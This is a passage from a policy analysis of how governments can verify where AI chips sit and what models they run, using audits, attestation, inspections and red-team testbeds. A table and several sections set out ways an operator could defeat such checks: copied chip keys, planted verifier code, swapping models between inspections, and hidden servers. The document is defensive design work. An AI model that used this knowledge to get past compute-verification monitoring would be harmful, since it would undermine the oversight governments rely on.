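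The largest audit networks show no similar improvement abroad. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the network audits they inspected in the 2025 survey, up from 34% a year earlier. If the four firms have found a much better way to audit, their foreign affiliates have apparently not adopted it.

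A supervisor of AI verifiers could make its results easier to interpret by publishing how it selects cases, how many findings it drops between the draft and the final report, and why it drops them. It should also combine file inspections with repeat tests, because a verifier can put invented measurements in a tidy file.

### Submitting a fictitious case

A supervisor can test a verifier by giving it a case whose correct answer the supervisor already knows. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products, this way. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products. The program certified 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on gasoline, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. Real companies contacted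 two of the fictitious manufacturers about buying their products.

The program had relied largely on what manufacturers reported about their own products, and it required an independent check for only 4 of the 20 products. Inspecting the program's files might also have revealed this, but the findings would have been easier to dismiss than the certification of a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The program soon began to require independent laboratory tests and third-party certification.

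To test an AI verifier, the government could prepare a set of chip reports from a fictional data center and plant ten faults in it, such as two reports from the same chip or a measurement from unapproved software. A verifier that catches each fault 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of catching all ten. To test the verifier's judgment, the government could write security documents for a fictional operator. The documents might promise a guard at every door but include a work schedule with no night shift.

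The verifier must not realize that it is being tested. That is difficult in a market with so few operators, because an unknown company with 10,000 AI servers would attract attention. The government could instead plant faults in a real case, but then it would have to keep the operator from warning the verifier. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes a condition at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. The verifier's contract should permit such tests, because otherwise the verifier could object to the deception afterwards.

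### An auditor of auditors

Some evaluators already submit to outside audits. METR has a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accounting firm examines an organization's controls over matters such as data security. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 1 report might therefore confirm that an evaluator had a sensible rule about who may open client files, but not that staff followed it. Neither type covers whether the evaluator's findings about AI models are correct.

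Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to oversee AI auditors much as the PCAOB oversees accountants. They consider credible oversight necessary for their plan to succeed. Such a body could accredit verifiers, inspect their files, repeat some of their work and test them with fictitious cases. It could also compare verifiers with one another, which a single client can't easily do.

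The industry could capture this body. Its inspectors would need the same rare skills as the verifiers, and might hesitate to punish a firm they used to work for or hope to join. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that such a body might supervise, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but they have an interest in how strict the rules are.

A small market also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose leniency is worth $20 million to a verifier over ten years. If the supervisor rechecks 20% of certificates, and a recheck exposes a false one 80% of the time, the chance of exposure is 16%. Lying then loses money on average only if exposure would cost the verifier more than $125 million. Losing its accreditation might cost that much, but if only two other verifiers were qualified, the verifier might reasonably doubt that the supervisor would revoke it.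 Accounting already has this problem, since the four largest firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Fines and a temporary ban on new clients would be more credible threats.

Governments can capture a supervisor too. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that part. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through fees, but the SEC approves its budget, so the fees did not protect it from cuts. A government that wanted a national AI company to succeed could appoint a lenient supervisor, and a government with a grudge against a company could use audits to punish it. Fixed terms for board members and a budget that no minister can cut would help. If several countries rely on a certificate, each could also appoint some of the inspectors.

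### What three state laws require

In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors. They would not apply to the data center in Malaysia, but they show how much independence legislators have been willing to require. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and a companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day. The Illinois law is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

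The main terms below come from the enacted texts, which for California are in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The state designates expert "independent verification organizations" under criteria due by 2028 | From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law | From 2028, large developers of frontier models must hire an auditor every year |
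| Independence | No operational or management dependence on the company; no fee that depends on the result | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | No financial interest in each other; no fee that depends on the result |
| Access | No right of access | No right of access, but the report must state material gaps in access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
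| Liability | An audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case | The state may refer an auditor's violations to the attorney general | Developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Loss of status | The state must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation | The state may remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct the violation | The audit provisions set up no accreditation to lose |

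Under all three laws, the company can choose and pay its own auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result is sensible, but the company can still hire someone more lenient next year. None of the laws requires random assignment, payment from a central fund or routine repetition of the auditor's work, so they leave out the main elements of the Gujarat experiment.

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. An audit firm can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company during the previous 12 months. The law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could accept one the day after signing a favorable report. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

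The legislature also weakened the legal effect of a certificate under SB 813. Under an earlier version, if a certified model caused harm, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted law drops the presumption and doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, so demand may be modest.

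DLA Piper (2026) considers Illinois's law the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. An earlier California law and New York's RAISE Act only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, puts the Illinois penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce them. The audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which these penalties are small.

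The Illinois audit mainly covers whether the developer complied with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. But a developer could pass by following a weak framework, so the audit might never determine whether the safeguards are adequate.

The state would also find it hard to check the Illinois auditor. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, which protects its secrets but leaves fewer records for anyone who later reviews the audit. The developer sends the state a redacted report, and DLA Piper finds no provision explicitly entitling any state body to the full version. California's AB 1405 makes checking easier, because auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years and the state may obtain information when it investigates a complaint. For licensed accountants,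 the state's accountancy board investigates instead. AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

These laws are still much firmer than the accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that dismissed its auditor over an unwelcome finding would break a promise under the accord, but from 2028 it would still have to give the state of Illinois an audit report every year.

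## Combining the checks and attacking the result

None of the checks so far covers the whole certificate for the 10,000 servers. Chip reports identify software but not buildings, inspectors see the machines on only a few days a year, and an operator can still deceive a well-paid, randomly assigned verifier. The government has to combine several checks but can't run all of them all the time.

A practical way to choose checks is to split the claim into parts that could be false separately. The operator's declaration has three: the 10,000 servers are in the named data center, they run the approved model, and no other model runs on undeclared machines. For each part, the government lists the ways the operator, the verifier or a supplier could make it false. It then picks a check that would expose each of these ways, and looks for a second check that would still work if someone had corrupted the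 first.

How often to repeat a check depends on how quickly the facts can change. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review events such as a new release when they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. An operator can load a different model in minutes, so the government should request chip reports at least daily, at times the operator can't predict. A building's layout rarely changes, so comparing it with the floor plan once a year and after any construction work may be enough.

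### Four levels of assurance

The choice also depends on how dishonest the operator might be. A few weeks of reading documents can expose a careless company, but probably not one that forges its documents. Brundage and colleagues express this difference in four AI Assurance Levels, which they designed for audits of leading AI developers:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Can detect | Can't detect | Assumes | Feasible |
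|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | The company's statements are largely true | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | The sample is representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
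| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Evasion methods that the system's designers didn't foresee | Well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | Possibly late 2027 |

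Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on significant investment starting soon. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible at the time. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The auditor relies less on what the company tells it at each higher level. At level 2, it repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that customers get the same model it examined. At level 3, it may investigate any system or decision, and someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, which none of the three state laws requires. Level 4 adds several independently chosen teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, hardware attestation, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips, and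 attacks on the verification system itself.

The operator in the example might do what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, and levels 1 and 2 are poorly suited to detecting such deception. But the levels apply to audits of a whole company, while the license concerns only where the servers are and what they run. The government can therefore use some level 4 methods on those two questions without paying for a level 4 audit of everything else. This would still be expensive, since the $9 million laboratory test of 300 chips would probably cost more than the estimate for a year's audit at level 4.

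### A pilot on Google's computers

A pilot in August 2026 addressed a problem that can arise at any of these levels. If an evaluator sends its test questions to an AI company, the company could train its model on them, but if the company hands over its model instead, it risks theft. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google let two outside bodies test a Gemini model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The two bodies were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the institute where Brundage works.

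According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), hardware attestation let the parties approve the code before the encrypted questions and the model's weights entered a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Google's cloud. In AVERI's own run, which used unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, only AVERI decrypted and graded the results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the same software had handled only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

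The evaluators still depended heavily on Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud. Someone with physical access can break into a TEE, and Google had both that access and a possible reason to want the questions. A data center owned by a third company would separate these roles, though Google would then have to trust that company with its weights. The scores also apply only to the weights Google loaded for the test. An auditor at level 2 would have to confirm separately that customers get the same weights.

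The pilot is good evidence that two organizations can run a confidential test together, but it covered only one model, which is much less than an audit of Google. AVERI presents itself as a think tank, not a large-scale auditor, and Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its audit pilots should take the field "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

### Where the certificate can still fail

The checks in the government's own plan also share dependencies. In the table below, (K) marks a result that depends on the chips' secret keys and on the chip maker's certificates for them. Two checks marked (K) in the same row can fail together.

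| Why the certificate is false | Rebuild the verifier's program | Test the chip reports | Time the replies | Visit and test 300 servers | Read the power meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst hides 300 servers that run the wrong software | No | Yes (K) | No | Yes (K) | No |
| A planted line in the verifier's program passes those 300 servers | Yes, if the published source code lacks the line | Yes (K) | No | Yes (K) | No |
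| The operator switches 1,000 servers to another model between visits | No | Yes, if repeated often (K) | No | No | No |
| 100 servers are in Shanghai, and replicas without keys fill their racks | No | No | Yes (K) | 95% likely (K) | No |
| 100 servers are in Shanghai, and the replicas hold copied keys | No | No | No | Only by opening the machines or timing a hard computation | No |
| 100 servers are in a warehouse across town | No | No | No | 95% likely | No |
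| 2,000 undeclared servers run in the next hall | No | No | No | Yes, if the inspectors find the hall | Yes, if it shares the connection |

Two checks can expose replicas that lack the keys, but an operator that copies the keys defeats both. Inspectors should therefore open the sampled machines and run the timed computation on every visit instead of waiting until something looks suspicious.

Only one check would catch an operator that switches to another model between visits. The government could add network taps and re-runs, which are expensive, or make it easy for the operator's staff to report a violation. An engineer whom the operator tells to load a forbidden model knows about it without needing a chip's key. Brundage and colleagues include rewards for whistleblowers in level 4. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, also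 wants technical checks to work alongside whistleblowers, intelligence and audits.

The declared list is another shared dependency, because the government tests, times and samples only the machines on it.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) suggests linking chip attestations with tamper-evident cameras and logs of who entered which area. This would help guard against copied keys, since extracting a key from a chip usually requires physical access to it. It would help much less if the cameras signed their recordings with keys from the same chip maker, or if someone had copied the keys at the factory, before the cameras were monitoring the chips.

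### What one shared key does to the odds

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared dependency matters. All the percentages here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose that three checks each miss a certain violation 20% of the time and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that all three rely on the same key, that there is a 5% chance that someone has compromised it, and that a compromised key defeats every check. The violation escapes either because the key is compromised or because the key is sound and all three checks miss anyway:

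0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

The shared key makes an undetected violation about seven times as likely. A fourth check of the same quality that relied on the same key would reduce the probability only to about 5.2%, and no number of such checks could bring it below 5%. A much poorer check that misses half of all violations but doesn't rely on the key would halve the probability to about 2.9%. So the government may gain more from a crude method such as interviewing staff than from another sophisticated test of the same signatures.

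The 5% chance of a compromised key matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. If the real chance were 1%, the total would be about 1.8%, and the key would still account for more than half of it. The checks can also fail together for other reasons. For example, an operator that learns the date of an inspection can prepare for the inspectors and the meter readings at the same time.

### Paying someone to break it

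The table relies on each check working as its designers intended, and an attack is the best way to find out whether it does. Lucid Computing plans such an attack over 18 months, using two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, in the cluster of a government-funded European research institute. The servers will handle real work during the tests.

The system has to verify three claims: where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. To verify location, Lucid adds a security board to each server. The board starts before the main processor, checks the firmware and gives the server an identity, which someone then audits against the server's physical location. To verify use, Lucid compares a signed list of declared jobs with readings of power use and network traffic. A TEE attests to which model is loaded. Another computer, the Assurance Node, compares all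 this evidence and issues a signed receipt.

The institute chooses the attacks without Lucid's review, and its attackers will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, replace firmware, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Lucid and the institute will agree on rules for publication before the tests begin, so that neither can withhold a failure. This is much better than a vendor testing its own product, but Lucid doesn't name the institute, so outsiders can't yet judge its independence.

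Lucid has set four targets:

- estimate the chips' computing work from their power use with an error of at most 10%
- detect an unauthorized change in the chips' location
- detect network traffic above approved limits
- fix every flaw rated high or critical that the attackers find

The first target is measurable but loose. One chip is about 6% of a 16-chip cluster, so a 10% error could hide its entire workload. In a data center with 10,000 servers, the same error could hide the work of 1,000. The second and third targets don't specify a detection rate or a limit on false alarms, so Lucid could arguably meet them by catching a single attempt. A relying party should ask how many attempts the attackers made. If the system caught all of 20 similar attempts, the relying party could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such attempts.

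Lucid designed the system so that it wouldn't depend on a single root of trust. But the Assurance Node receives the evidence from every layer and issues the receipt, so an attacker who controlled it might issue a clean receipt despite several alarms. The institute should attack the node early. A relying party that could examine some of the signed evidence directly would depend less on the node.

Lucid concludes that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The project used 16 chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and nobody has solved the problem of scaling the system up to 100,000. The hardest parts would be putting enough devices in the path of the data and making sure that technicians had installed them correctly. The system can't detect undeclared computers. It can measure and limit accidental leaks of information through signals such as power use, but it can't eliminate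 them.

Amodo says the testbed is already running. Neither company appears to have published any results, which is not yet a bad sign in a project of this length. If the tests end and no failures have been published, relying parties should ask for the publication rules that Lucid promised.

Amodo also grades progress across the field in its Verification SitRep, which concentrates on systems that re-run a sample of an operator's work. Lucid Computing relays the main grades:

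| Area | Grade in Amodo's SitRep, as Lucid relays it |
|---|---|
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Assurance that network taps are correctly installed | Not on track |
| Security of the computers that re-run the work | Not on track |
| Reporting of results | Not on track |
| Attacks on re-run systems | Not started |

Lucid adds that the underlying algorithms have made significant progress, and that Amodo ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Both companies have an interest in these grades. Amodo is building its own re-run system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and Lucid uses the low grades to justify its testbed. But the grades fit the other evidence, since the taps in Cankaya's design exist mainly as estimates and a simulation. If a government signed a treaty soon, it would have better methods for recomputing an answer than for securing the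 computer used to recompute it.

### Whether another layer is worth having

Each additional check costs money, exposes more secrets and adds components that someone has to trust. The money matters least for large sites. The 80,000 AI chips in the example would cost $2.4 billion at $30,000 each, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.04%. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps on a data center's outside connections at less than 0.01% of the site's cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder, and storing the recorded traffic costs extra. A company with only 50 eight-chip servers would have about $12 million worth of chips, so the same audit would add more than 8%. For a license of that size, chip reports and an occasional visit may be all that is reasonable.

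Skilled reviewers are harder to find than funding. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google system that uses attestation to protect AI requests. The work took 100 person-days, including 15 for a public summary, and the detailed review covered only selected components. If a verifier released new software every month and each release needed a quarter of that effort, reviewing them would take 300 person-days a year. Governments that rely on the same verifier could share the work if each trusted the others' reviewers.

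The secrecy objection is stronger, because each inspector, camera and network device creates another way for model weights or customer data to be stolen or leaked. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore requires that a verification system not lower the security of the site it monitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises with monitored devices, and giving different auditors access to different parts of the operation. But dividing the evidence can hide a violation. One team might see high power use on Sunday night while another sees an empty job list for the same hours, and neither would find anything wrong. Someone has to compare the two records, even if that person sees only times and totals.

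Whether a new trusted component weakens the system depends on how the government uses it. With the three independent checks that each miss a violation 20% of the time, a false claim gets through 0.8% of the time if the operator has to pass all three. Requiring a fourth check can't raise that figure, even if someone has corrupted the new check. If the operator may choose any one of the three, as it might under a license that accepts "an inspection or an attestation", a false claim gets through about 49% of the time. The government should therefore add new checks as further requirements, not as alternatives, and should avoid dropping an old check because a newer one looks more advanced.

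Requiring operators to pass every check exposes honest ones to more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time, an honest operator faces at least one false alarm in about 14% of rounds. The government could act only when at least two checks raise an alarm, which would cut false alarms to about 0.7% of rounds, but the government would then miss about 10% of violations instead of 0.8%. A better policy is to check again after any single alarm, preferably with a method that doesn't share a key, a supplier or an inspector with the check that raised it, and to penalize only violations that the second check confirms.
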